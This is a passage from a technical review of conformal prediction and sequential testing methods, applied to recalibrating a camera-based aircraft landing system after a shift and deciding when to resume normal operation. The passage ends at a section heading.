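Xu and colleagues also let the engineers choose which landings to survey without biasing the result. The engineers set a probability q of surveying each landing, using only its image and earlier data, and a random draw then decides whether they survey it. Each miss they find counts as 1/q misses, and a landing they don't survey counts as none.

Suppose 80% of landings are in clear weather with a 2% miss rate, and 20% are in fog with a 17% miss rate. The overall miss rate is 5%. If surveyors check every foggy landing but only 30% of clear ones, 8.8% of the landings they check are misses. Counting each miss in clear weather as 1/0.3 = 3.3 misses brings the estimate back to 5% on average. This only works if the engineers know each landing's probability of being checked and never set it to zero, which rules out informally checking whatever looks interesting.

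The best probability of labelling a landing is proportional to the engineers' uncertainty about whether it is a miss, measured as a standard deviation. In this example, they should label a foggy landing about 2.7 times as often as a clear one. The vision model can estimate this uncertainty. Bad estimates waste labels, but the guarantee still holds.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with a 10% limit on the risk, 95% confidence and labels for 30% of cases. For the same number of labels, model-guided labelling reached better thresholds than labelling every case or a random 30%, both in a simulation and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of trials with an unsafe threshold stayed below 5%.

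The method saves labels but not necessarily time. Because one miss can now count as several, the gambler must place smaller bets. If q can be as low as 0.3, the largest permitted λ falls from 1.05 to 0.30, and reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least 199 landings, of which surveyors check about 88. An airline that can survey every landing will usually finish sooner by doing so, but selective checking is faster when the surveyors can't keep up with the landings.

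The guarantees from Hultberg and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues both assume that landings are independent and come from one fixed distribution. They still hold if someone looks at the data early, but they don't cover a second distribution change during the collection.

### Setting a threshold from very few scores

An operator might prefer a provisional threshold to several more days without one. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how accurate an early threshold can be when the date of the change is publicly known in advance, as with a new market rule. Its *restarted quantile* discards all old scores on that date and recomputes the threshold after each new score.

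Li measures the *reliability gap*, the average distance between the threshold's true coverage and the target. This counts too much coverage as an error as well as too little, although only the second is dangerous for an aircraft. For independent scores, the gap after n scores is at most

0.8883/√n + max(α, 1 − α)/n.

The first term reflects sampling error. The share of a sample below a given level typically differs from the true share by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and an error in that share becomes an error in coverage. Quadrupling the number of landings therefore roughly halves the gap. The second term comes from choosing a threshold between two neighbouring scores.

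Li also proves that no method can make the gap shrink faster than 1/√n for every distribution in a broad class, even if it knows the date of the change. This lower bound has the same rate as the upper bound but is much smaller. With 49 scores and a 10% target, the lower bound is about 0.2 percentage points, while a tighter version of the upper bound is about 11. Better methods could still reduce the gap by a constant factor.

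In 1,000 simulations with a 90% coverage target, the average outcome jumped by five standard deviations of the noise. At the 50th forecast after the jump, the restarted quantile had a coverage error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods that were not given the date of the jump. When nothing had changed, restarting gave an error of 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for one of the adaptive methods. Restarting after a false alarm can therefore double the coverage error, because it discards good data.

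The real cases were less favourable:

- After a reform of the Texas electricity market, the restarted quantile's gap on the 50th day was 9.1 points. Two adaptive methods did clearly worse and two did slightly better, at 7.6 points, though the data could not separate those two from the restart.
- After 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, the gap in forecasts of Treasury yields averaged 12.8 points on the tenth day. All five adaptive methods did better, with gaps between 6.8 and 8.8 points.
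- When Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement, an interval set beforehand to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 51.5% over the next 400 days. But at the 50th forecast, restarting did not solve the problem, and the smallest gap of any method was 45.3 points.

The interest-rate decisions usually changed the size of the errors very little, so discarding the old scores did more harm than good. The Australian change was large enough to justify a restart. Coverage can exceed a 90% target by at most 10 points, so a gap of 45 points means coverage had fallen below 45%. The errors probably kept growing after the announced date, in which case the first 49 scores did not represent the later ones. An airline would have the same problem if a loose camera mount kept moving.

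#### Why two scores are not enough

The restarted quantile produces a finite threshold after only two scores, whereas the standard conformal rule needs nine for a 90% target. But the restarted quantile interpolates between neighbouring scores instead of rounding up to the next rank, so its average coverage stays below the target for some time. Li calculates that with two scores the expected coverage is about 63% if all error sizes up to a maximum are equally likely. With 49 scores, it is 88.4% under the same assumption.

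For the aircraft's 5% target, the method would lower the minimum from 19 landings to two, but expected coverage would be about 65%. An airline can discard old scores after a large change, as Li does, but it should use the standard rank and stay in its fallback mode until it has enough landings.

### Late outcomes and recovery time

When engineers recalibrate with a batch of landings, waiting two days for the true positions extends the suspension by two days. Late outcomes do more harm to adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its setting after every case, because they delay every adjustment.

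*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ cases splits the method into τ separate sequences, each learning from only one case in τ. With a delay of five, the sixth setting depends on the first outcome, and the eleventh setting depends on the sixth outcome. The worst-case bound on the gap between the running miss rate and the target becomes τ times as large.

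For the aircraft, the two-day delay is about 80 landings, so the earlier limit of 191/T becomes 15,280/T. Guaranteeing that the share of misses is within one percentage point of the target would then take more than 1.5 million landings, or about 105 years at 40 a day, compared with 16 months without the delay. Actual results are usually much better than these limits, but an operator could not base a safety case on those results.

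In practice, methods are usually compared by *recovery time*, the number of cases until coverage returns to the target after a change. El Halabi and Brandt measured it in simulations with a 90% target. They calculated coverage over the latest 100 cases and counted the steps from when it fell below 89% until it first returned to that level. The table gives some of their results for a sudden shift in the average error, with thresholds computed from the latest 250 scores. A delay of one means each outcome arrives before the next prediction.

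| Size of the shift | Delay 1 | Delay 5 | Delay 20 | Delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 99 | 151 | 192 | 178 |
| 2 standard deviations | 101 | 158 | 150 | 143 |
| 4 standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 119 | 114 |

Longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper, but did not always make it last longer. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that this is partly because they selected a step size for each delay, and the longest delays received larger steps. They chose these sizes using results from the same simulations, whereas an operator would have to choose before the change. The measurement also adds to the measured recovery time, because a cluster of misses stays in a 100-case average for 100 steps. Coverage may therefore have recovered much faster than a measured time near 100 steps suggests.

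The step size also limits how quickly any such method responds. If the rule adjusts the threshold directly with a step of 1 cm and a 5% target, each miss raises it by 0.95 cm. Moving from 0.8 m to 1.0 m then takes at least 22 misses, and on each of these landings the error exceeds the controller's current bound. Li proves that if the step is tuned for long-run accuracy, the recovery time grows with the square root of the total length of the data stream. A restart avoids this because its accuracy depends only on the number of new scores.

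#### Updating the old errors

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, try to shorten recovery by updating the scores as well as the threshold. Most adaptive methods keep each score as it was when the model made the prediction, so after a change the calibration set contains errors from outdated versions of the model, even if the current version has learned the new relation. Jun and Ohn's method refits the model after every case and recalculates all the recent errors. For each past case, it uses the prediction the current model would have made if it had been fitted without that case.

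Jun and Ohn ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps in which the relation between input and outcome changed after step 250. With a 90% target, the method covered 90.5% of outcomes with an average interval width of 2.89. The same type of model without the adjustment covered 95.5% with a width of 4.13. The improvement is therefore mainly in the width of the intervals, which were about 30% narrower. Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of steps until coverage returns to its target, but they show it through curves of coverage over 250 steps and do not report a number.

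The method requires a model that can be refitted quickly with a formula, such as *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts from a weighted combination of past outcomes. It therefore does not apply directly to the aircraft's neural network. It also guarantees only the long-run share of misses.

A short recovery time does not mean that a new guarantee holds. If true coverage is still 85%, 100 independent landings have about a one in six chance of showing at least 89% coverage. An operator who checks the average after every landing and stops at the first good value will often resume too early. Recovery time is useful for comparing methods in simulations, where the true coverage is known, but an airline needs a sample size planned in advance or an anytime-valid bound.

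### When landings are not independent

The sample sizes above assume independent landings, but landings on the same day share weather, and successive landings by one aircraft share its faults. If all 40 landings on a day had the same error, 59 landings would amount to only two independent observations.

A rule of thumb from survey sampling is to divide the number of landings by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number per day and r is the correlation between misses on the same day. With 40 landings a day and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 4.9. The high-confidence minimum for a 5% target rises from 59 landings to about 290, and the suspension lengthens from 3.5 days to about 9. For a 0.1% target, the suspension lengthens from 77 days to about a year. The formula is meant for the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a threshold set by the largest errors.

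Li proves that if the dependence between scores fades quickly enough over time, the gap still shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, but with a constant that depends on how quickly the dependence fades. In an extreme simulation where the whole sample was probably a single score repeated, the gap was about 40 percentage points after 10 scores and 41 after 1,000. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that dependence may reduce the effective number of observations in their calibration window, which could explain why results were worse for some strongly correlated processes than for independent ones.

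Correlation also makes a large sample less informative about the next landing. In another of Li's simulations, each score had a 50% chance of repeating the previous one. After 1,000 scores, the threshold's overall coverage was within 1.3 points of the target on average, but the chance of covering the next score, given the scores so far, was off by 9.1 points. An airline's threshold can therefore be correct over the month but too low for the rest of a bad morning.

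Spreading the sample over more days helps more than adding landings on the same day. If landings on different days are independent, the engineers can choose one landing at random from each day and apply the original counts without a correction. Collecting the 59 landings would then take 61 days, including the wait for the surveyors.

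## Checking the new error bound against the rest of the control system

Suppose a mechanic knocks the camera mount, and the engineers recalibrate the camera in its new position. The largest error in 59 new landings is 1.3 m, so they can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of landings will have a larger error. This bound is valid, but a separate team proved the flight controller safe only for errors up to 1.0 m. The proof does not cover six of the 59 landings, which had errors above 1.0 m.

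The original 0.8 m threshold was below this limit. The calibration data and the proof together support a safety claim only while the calibrated bound is no larger than the proved one. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) studies a similar system that lands an aircraft by camera from 2,300 m out. In that paper, a *perception contract* is a bound on the camera's error that meets two conditions. The camera's real errors must stay within the bound, and the controller must be safe for every error the bound permits. Widening the bound always makes the first condition easier to meet but can make the second impossible to prove.

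### Three ways to close the gap

The first option is to prove the controller again for 1.3 m. Such proofs often use *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the aircraft could reach under the permitted errors and checks that none is unsafe. In a simplified version, the aircraft must stay within 2.0 m of the centre line. The camera reports the sideways offset with an error of at most b, the controller removes half of the reported offset, and wind then pushes the aircraft up to 0.5 m sideways. If the offset was at most x before this step, afterwards it is at most

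0.5x + 0.5b + 0.5.

With b = 1.0 m, an aircraft that starts within 2.0 m stays within 2.0 m. With b = 1.3 m, the worst case rises to 2.3 m and the proof fails. A constant camera error and a steady wind could push the aircraft that far, so no other proof could establish the 2.0 m limit.

In more complex systems, the calculated reachable sets are larger than the true ones, and a proof can fail for that reason alone. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) reduces this problem by giving each region of the state space its own error bound. A proof that fails with an error bound of 1.3 m throughout the approach might succeed with 1.3 m far from the runway and 0.7 m near touchdown. The paper tests the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using a camera and on a one-tenth-scale racing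 car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that varied only with time.

The second option is to switch to a slower controller that engineers have already proved safe for larger errors. The proof has to be prepared in advance, because a new one can take too long to produce during a suspension. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this by dividing the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, trying to verify each box, and keeping those that pass. An airline could build a similar library of controllers and error bounds. Suppose the library contains a slower controller for use only in light wind, when the wind pushes the aircraft at most 0.25 m between corrections. In the simplified model, this controller is safe for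 errors up to 1.5 m.

Choosing 1.5 m after seeing the data does not weaken the 95% confidence, because any error within 1.3 m is also within 1.5 m. But the 59 landings took place without this controller. If a slower approach changes the camera images, the 1.3 m threshold may not apply to that approach.

The third option is to keep the 1.0 m limit and state how often errors may exceed it. The observed miss rate is 6 in 59, or 10.2%, but the true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate p at which six or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance:

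Σ C(59, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to 6.

Here C(59, k) is the number of ways to choose which k landings are misses. The solution is p = 19.1%. With ten times as many landings and the same share of misses, the bound would still be about 12.5%. Li and colleagues use a simpler formula, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. For 59 landings and 95% confidence, it adds 15.9 points, which gives a looser bound of 26.1%.

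Both formulas require a limit chosen independently of the landings, as the 1.0 m limit was. Li and colleagues' algorithm fits its error bound to the same samples it counts, so an exact guarantee would need a second set of samples.

A miss rate of up to 19.1% means that the proof may fail to cover up to 19.1% of landings, though those landings may still be safe. Another safeguard could make this rate acceptable. If a pilot can rescue at least 90% of the landings with large camera errors, at most about 1.9% of all landings lack protection. The airline would have to measure this rescue rate on those landings specifically, because a pilot who handles ordinary landings well may do worse when the aircraft is already off course.

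### Adding up the miss probabilities

The controller's proof depends on more than the camera. Suppose it also assumes that the wind stays below a limit, which it exceeds on at most 1% of landings, and that the brakes reach a stated force, which they fall short of on at most 0.5%. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one assumption fails is no more than the sum of their failure probabilities. Raising the bound on the camera's miss rate from 5% to 19.1% therefore raises the total from 6.5% to 20.6%.

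The union bound holds even if the failures are correlated, which matters because a storm can bring both strong wind and poor images. Assuming independence would lower the bound only from 6.5% to 6.4%, so the airline would gain little from an assumption that would be hard to defend.

If the airline wants a total of 5%, the camera can use only 3.5%. A high-confidence threshold then needs at least 85 fresh landings instead of 59. The chances that the statistical claims themselves are wrong also add up. If the camera, wind and brake claims each hold with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. To restore 95% overall, the engineers could set δ to 1.67% for each claim, which raises the camera's minimum to 115 landings.

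The bound requires far more calibration data when there are many events to add. A camera may produce 100 estimates during one approach, and the proof requires all of them to be within the limit. If each estimate were calibrated separately, a 5% target would allow each a miss rate of only 0.05%, and even the average guarantee would need at least 1,999 landings. Geng and colleagues note that such bounds become too conservative to be practical over long periods. Using the largest error in each approach as the score avoids this, because each landing then has one score and the minimum for a 5% target is again 19 landings.

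When one component changes, the engineers must recheck every claim that assumes something about it or that rests on data it influenced.

| What changes | What to recheck | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's alignment | Camera threshold, the match with the controller's proof, and the trigger for the fallback | Wind and brake claims |
| The controller | Its proof, the camera threshold, the trigger, and the brake claim if touchdown speed changes | How often the wind exceeds a given speed |
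| The brakes | Brake claim and the part of the proof about stopping | Camera threshold, if the approach stays the same |

#### Confidence in the assumptions during a run

The union bound gives a failure rate over many landings, whereas Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that a proof applies to the run in progress. A monitor for each of the proof's assumptions outputs the probability that the assumption holds. The simplest way to combine these probabilities is to multiply them, which assumes independence. If two monitors each output 90%, the combined confidence is 81%. The union bound would give 80% without that assumption.

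The theorem requires the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. If the monitors can be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂, a combined confidence of x guarantees a probability of at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂) that both assumptions hold. For example, if each monitor can be wrong by up to five percentage points, a combined confidence of 81% guarantees a probability of only about 58%.

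Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on 2,002 simulated runs of an underpowered car that had to climb a hill. The average gap between reported confidence and the frequency of safe outcomes was 13 percentage points for the product of the monitors' confidences, compared with 29 and 24 for the individual monitors. In 194 simulated runs of an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the product's gap was 11 points, about the same as the better monitor's. These errors are too large to certify a 5% miss rate. The researchers suggest using confidence monitoring as an early warning rather than as the final test of safety.

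### When the new threshold changes the data

Using a new threshold can also invalidate it. If the controller flies more cautiously when the threshold rises, the aircraft follows a different path and the camera captures different images, so the errors differ from those used to set the threshold.

Suppose the controller takes the threshold as a setting. When the setting is 1.0 m, 95% of errors are at most 1.3 m. Each extra 10 cm in the setting raises this 95% level by 3 cm, because a more cautious approach keeps the aircraft at awkward viewing angles for longer. The engineers recalibrate after each round and use the new 95% level as the next setting. The table also shows a case where each extra 10 cm raises the level by 12 cm. Both cases ignore sampling error.

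| Round | Setting with the 3 cm response | Setting with the 12 cm response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 2 | 1.30 m | 1.30 m |
| 3 | 1.39 m | 1.66 m |
| 4 | 1.42 m | 2.09 m |
| 5 | 1.43 m | 2.61 m |

With the weaker response, the setting converges to 1.43 m, but with the stronger one it keeps growing until no controller can work with it. Even with the weaker response, coverage is below 95% before the setting converges. In round 2, for example, the controller uses 1.30 m when the true 95% level is already 1.39 m.

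A library of controllers can cause a different failure, which is endless switching between them. Suppose the 95% error bound is 1.3 m for landings flown by the normal controller and 0.9 m for landings flown by a slower one, which gets sharper images. If the airline uses the normal controller whenever the latest bound is at most 1.0 m, the 0.9 m bound will trigger a switch to the normal controller, and the 1.3 m bound will then trigger a switch back. This rule is wrong because the 0.9 m bound applies only to landings flown by the slower controller. The airline should stay with the slower controller.

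#### When repeated updates settle

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this feedback. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use returns the same model.

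"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when εβ/γ is below 1. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss function can change, and γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times the previous change. Retraining can fail to converge if the ratio is 1 or more, or if the loss doesn't satisfy the β or γ bound. In one of the paper's examples, the model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, much like the airline's two controllers.

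This theorem does not directly cover a conformal threshold. Setting a threshold at a ranked score is equivalent to minimising a loss made of two straight lines, which lacks the smoothness and curvature the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without the curvature condition, but makes a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. The aircraft example follows a simpler form of the same principle, because it settles when each change in the setting causes a smaller change in the errors.

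A system can settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest risk. The aircraft could likewise settle at a threshold above the limit of every controller in the library.

#### Adding a margin before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address the loss of coverage between rounds. They study vehicles whose movements influence the people or vehicles around them. Their method starts with a setting known to be safe and repeats four steps:

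1. Operate with the current setting r and collect independent runs.
2. Compute a high-confidence threshold q from those runs.
3. Choose the smallest new setting r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. The gain κ limits how much any score can rise for each unit of change in the setting.
4. Plan with r′, if a plan exists that is safe for all errors up to r′.

For the aircraft with the weaker response, κ is 0.3. Starting from r = 1.0 m and q = 1.3 m, the rule gives r′ = (1.3 − 0.3 × 1.0)/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 m. The extra 13 cm allows in advance for the change that the new setting will cause. (The initial 1.0 m setting was not safe here, so this shows only how the update works.)

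This gives the next setting a high-confidence guarantee in every round, whether or not the settings converge. Proving convergence requires a stronger condition, that κ is below 1/3. Sampling errors can have a large effect when κ is close to that limit. With κ = 0.3, an error of up to 2 cm in each round's threshold could leave the setting as much as 20 cm from its resting point.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian, using 1,000 runs per round and a coverage target of 90%. With the margin, coverage stayed at the target while the safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path shrank to about 0.78 m. When they recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds but recovered once the radius settled. When they computed the threshold only once, the radius was about 0.54 m and coverage was near zero.

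A second simulation flew one drone among five others. The gain was 0.6, outside the range of the convergence proof, but the radius still fell from 8 m to about 1 m within five rounds. No method caused a collision, even those without the margin, so this test is weak evidence that the margin is necessary. The method took the largest of five separately calibrated 90% thresholds, which guarantees 90% coverage for each drone. By the union bound, this guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together, though measured coverage stayed above 90%.

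The main obstacle for the aircraft is finding κ. The proof assumes that small changes in control cause limited changes in the surroundings, and these limits can grow quickly over a long run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow estimates from data, but an estimate that is too low makes the margin too small. With a camera, a slight change of path can also bring glare into view and cause a sudden jump in the network's error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of margin for controllers that keep a system away from unsafe states or steer it towards a target, so its method also requires a limit on how far each update can raise the scores.

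#### Using what the controller knows about its own choices

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a trusted controller to decide how far a new one may depart from it. It compares how likely the two controllers are to choose each action, without modelling how the world responds. This suits controllers that choose actions partly at random, since two controllers that always choose different actions have no overlap to compare. The guarantee also requires stable surrounding conditions, so after an alarm the airline would need data from a trusted controller operating under the new conditions.

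Another approach is to reweight the old scores. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in principle handle data in which each case depends on all the earlier ones. The method considers every possible order of the observed cases. It weights each case by the total probability of the orders in which that case comes last, divided by the total probability of all orders. If every order is equally likely, this reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

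The general version is impractical because it requires the probability of every possible order of the landings, and ten landings already have more than 3.6 million orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore derive faster versions for systems that choose their own inputs in a known way, such as a program that selects the next protein to test. In simulated protein design and data selection, these versions maintained coverage where existing methods failed. They require the relation between input and outcome to stay the same, so they could correct for a controller that visits different states but not for a camera mount that keeps moving.

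The airline can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the slower controller before calibrating and keeping its settings constant. It would then fly 59 new landings in suitable wind with a pilot ready to take over. If the largest error is at most 1.5 m, the calibration data and the proof apply to the same controller. If it is larger, this controller also fails the check and the suspension continues.

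## Judging whether the change has ended and resuming normal operation

If all 59 errors are at most 1.5 m, the new bound is small enough for the slower controller's proof. The bound remains valid only while later landings resemble those 59, so the airline also needs evidence that the change is over. The right next step depends on the pattern in the data since the alarm.

| The data | Example | Response |
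|---|---|---|
| Have settled in a new state | The camera mount is bent but rigid | Recalibrate on landings after the alarm, then resume |
| Have returned to the old state | A mechanic has realigned the mount | Check the old threshold on new landings, then reuse it |
| Are still moving | The mount is loose and slips a little on each landing | Stay in the fallback mode and repair the mount |

Landings soon after an alarm can be misleading because the change may still be under way. In *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021) distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones, where examples from the new distribution become more common as those from the old one become rarer. If an airline replaces its cameras one aircraft at a time, the fleet's landings are a mixture of old and new until the last replacement, and a threshold set from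 landings in the middle of that period fits neither camera.

### Why a quiet monitor is weak evidence

Suppose the engineers resume if 20 new landings show no more than two misses, where a miss now means an error above 1.5 m. If the true miss rate is 10%, twice the target, the camera passes with probability

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ + 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 68%.

An acceptable camera, with a miss rate of exactly 5%, passes 92% of the time. That is only about 1.4 times as often as the bad camera passes, so a pass is weak evidence that a camera is acceptable.

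Running a monitor for longer helps, but small increases in the miss rate take a long time to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method takes longer, on average, to detect a smaller rise in the model's average loss. In the aircraft example, a gambler bets that the miss rate is above 5% and raises the alarm when their wealth reaches 20. Even with the best constant bet, the alarm takes about 145 landings if the true rate is 10%, 800 if it is 7% and 3,000 if it is 6%. At 40 landings a day, a camera with a 6% miss rate would typically operate for 75 days before the alarm.

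A monitor that compares new landings only with each other tests whether conditions are changing, so it cannot detect a camera that is consistently bad, such as one with a steady miss rate of 30%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates this with a simulated classifier. When all the data came from a harmful new distribution, the test martingales did not grow. When the first 100 cases came from the old distribution, only a small fraction of the 50 martingales detected the change, although it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Slow drift was also difficult to detect, and the martingales behaved much the same whether the drift was harmless or harmful.

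### Testing whether the miss rate is low enough

The airline can instead require positive evidence that the miss rate is below its target. Podkopaev and Ramdas provide the tools for this, although they designed their method to raise alarms. They calculate an upper bound on the model's old error rate from a fixed sample and update a lower bound on its new error rate as outcomes arrive. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which they usually divide equally between the two bounds.

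This alarm ignores changes that do little harm. In one experiment, it monitored prediction sets for small photographs with three levels of artificial fog added. The sets were built to have a miss rate of at most 10%. The alarm was set to allow that rate to rise by five percentage points, and only the heaviest fog consistently triggered it.

To resume, the airline needs the opposite bound, an *anytime-valid upper bound* on the new miss rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas include one in their review of the underlying mathematics. The engineers can construct it from the bet that Xu and colleagues use to test a candidate threshold. The engineers keep the error limit fixed and start one gambler for every possible miss rate m, replacing α with m in the bet. Once a gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, the engineers rule out that gambler's m. The largest remaining m is the upper bound. As before, they can recalculate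 the bound after every landing and stop when it is low enough.

With λ = 0.5, a gambler's wealth after n landings with k misses is

(1 + m/2)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × ((1 + m)/2)ᵏ.

Setting this equal to 20 gives the bound for δ = 5%. The table is based on an assumed miss rate of 2% of landings and includes two added days for the surveyors to check the positions.

| Landings | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate | Time |
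|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 15.0% | 3.3 days |
| 100 | 2 | 8.8% | 4.5 days |
| 200 | 4 | 5.7% | 7 days |
| 300 | 6 | 4.7% | 9.5 days |
| 500 | 10 | 3.9% | 14.5 days |

The observed miss rate is 2% in every row, but the airline cannot claim to meet its 5% target until it has more than 200 landings. If the engineers had fixed the sample size at 300 in advance, six misses would have given a bound of 3.9% instead of 4.7%. The 4.7% bound is higher because it must remain valid even if the engineers look at the data every day.

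### What the bound means under drift

This bound assumes that all the landings have the same miss rate. Suppose three of the first 300 landings after the alarm are misses, which gives a bound of 3.4%. The mount then slips, and ten of the next 100 landings are misses. The assumption allows the engineers to keep the lowest bound they have calculated, so they would still claim 3.4% when the current rate is about 10%. Recalculating from all 400 landings gives 5.9%, which is also too low.

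For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, the *conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein* bound. It adds a margin to the observed average loss, based on how far each loss was from the average of the earlier ones. It remains valid when the miss rate varies, but it only covers the *running risk*, the average expected loss over all cases so far:

R⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/t) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ),

where rᵢ is the expected loss in case i. In the example, this average is 3.25% if the true rate was 1% for the first 300 landings and 10% for the next 100. A valid upper bound on the average could therefore be 5% while one landing in ten is a miss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors the average risk over all cases so far.

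An average is more useful for raising an alarm than for resuming. If the average miss rate is above 5%, some landings had a rate above 5%, so there is a problem to investigate. Podkopaev and Ramdas consistently detected harmful drift this way in a simulation where the mix of classes changed after every 200 cases. But an average below 5% does not show that the next landing has a low miss rate. The engineers can start a new bound from a later landing, though it still averages over all the landings since then. They need separate evidence that the miss rate has stopped changing before they use any such bound to resume.

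### A rule for resuming

A reasonable rule for the airline has five steps:

1. Use only landings after the alarm, flown with the controller and in the conditions that the airline intends to resume.
2. Check that these landings are consistent with a single distribution.
3. Calculate an anytime-valid upper bound on their miss rate.
4. Resume when the bound is below a level stricter than the one for suspending.
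5. Begin with a trial period in which a pilot is ready to take over.

For the second step, the engineers can rank all the errors by size and compare the average rank in the first half of the sample with the average in the second half. They then shuffle the order many times and see how often chance produces a difference at least as large. With 480 landings and a 5% false-failure rate, this check has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of seven percentile points between the halves. Like a monitor that bets on the average rank, it would usually miss a fault that causes gross errors on only 4% of landings, so the engineers should also compare the number of misses in each half. Five misses in the first half and 14 in the second would be a warning, since chance produces a split at least that uneven only about 6% of the time.

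Passing these checks does not prove that the data are stable, so the airline should also have a physical reason to think the change is over. For example, a mechanic might tighten the mount and measure its position again after several days of flying. The sample also needs to cover enough time, because two weeks of landings in June cannot show how the camera will behave in winter.

Adding the homogeneity check does not weaken the upper bound, because the check can only prevent the airline from resuming. But each new attempt after a failed check is another chance to approve a bad camera. To keep the total probability of approving one within 5%, the engineers can allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on. If the true miss rate is 2% and the level for resuming is 4%, each halving adds about 110 landings to an attempt.

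#### Why resuming needs a stricter level

If the airline suspends and resumes use of the camera at the same miss rate, small changes in conditions can make it switch repeatedly. Suppose that threshold is 5% and the true rate varies between 4.5% and 5.5% with the weather. With enough data in each period, the camera would pass the test in good weather and trigger an alarm in bad weather. The airline can avoid this by suspending when a lower bound on the miss rate exceeds 5% but resuming only when the upper bound is below 4%. The rate can then rise by one percentage point after resumption without exceeding the target.

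If the true miss rate is 2%, the upper bound takes about 265 landings to fall below 5% and 473 to fall below 4%. The gap extends the wait from about nine days to 14. It also excludes some acceptable cameras. A camera with a true miss rate of 4.5% meets the target but has at most a 5% chance of ever passing the 4% test. The airline would have to improve the camera or find a controller that tolerates larger errors.

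#### The trial period

The trial can reveal problems that the test landings missed, such as an unusual approach path at one airport. Suppose the airline returns to its fallback if the immediate ground readings show six or more misses in the first 100 landings. A camera with a 10% miss rate would fail this trial 94% of the time, and a camera with a 2% rate would fail 1.5% of the time. But a camera at exactly the 5% target would fail 38% of the time, so a failed trial is a reason to investigate and does not prove that the guarantee is false.

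The airline should choose all these levels before any alarm, when nobody is under pressure to resume. The US medical regulator, the FDA, can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future updates to AI-enabled device software in advance, according to its nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that an update needs a new submission if it cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

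### Resuming too early or too late

Resuming too early exposes aircraft to errors that the safety proof does not cover, while resuming too late prolongs the costs and risks of the fallback. One way to weigh these is to compare the expected harm from a day of camera landings with that from another day in the fallback. If a day with a bad camera does 50 times as much harm as a day in the fallback, the airline should resume only when the probability that the camera is bad is below 1/50, or 2%.

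With δ at 5%, a camera whose miss rate is above the resumption level has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. The probability that an approved camera is bad can be higher than δ, because it also depends on how many repairs fail. If half of repairs fail and every good camera eventually passes, up to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%, of approved cameras are bad. If nine in ten repairs fail because nobody has found the real cause, up to 0.045/0.145, or 31%, of approved cameras are bad.

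Reducing δ to 0.2% brings the 31% below 2%, but the gamblers then need a wealth of 500 to rule out a miss rate. If the true miss rate is 2%, getting a bound below 4% then takes about 27 days instead of 14. Finding the cause of the alarm can therefore save almost two weeks of data collection, because a repair that probably worked needs less statistical evidence.

### Returning to an earlier state

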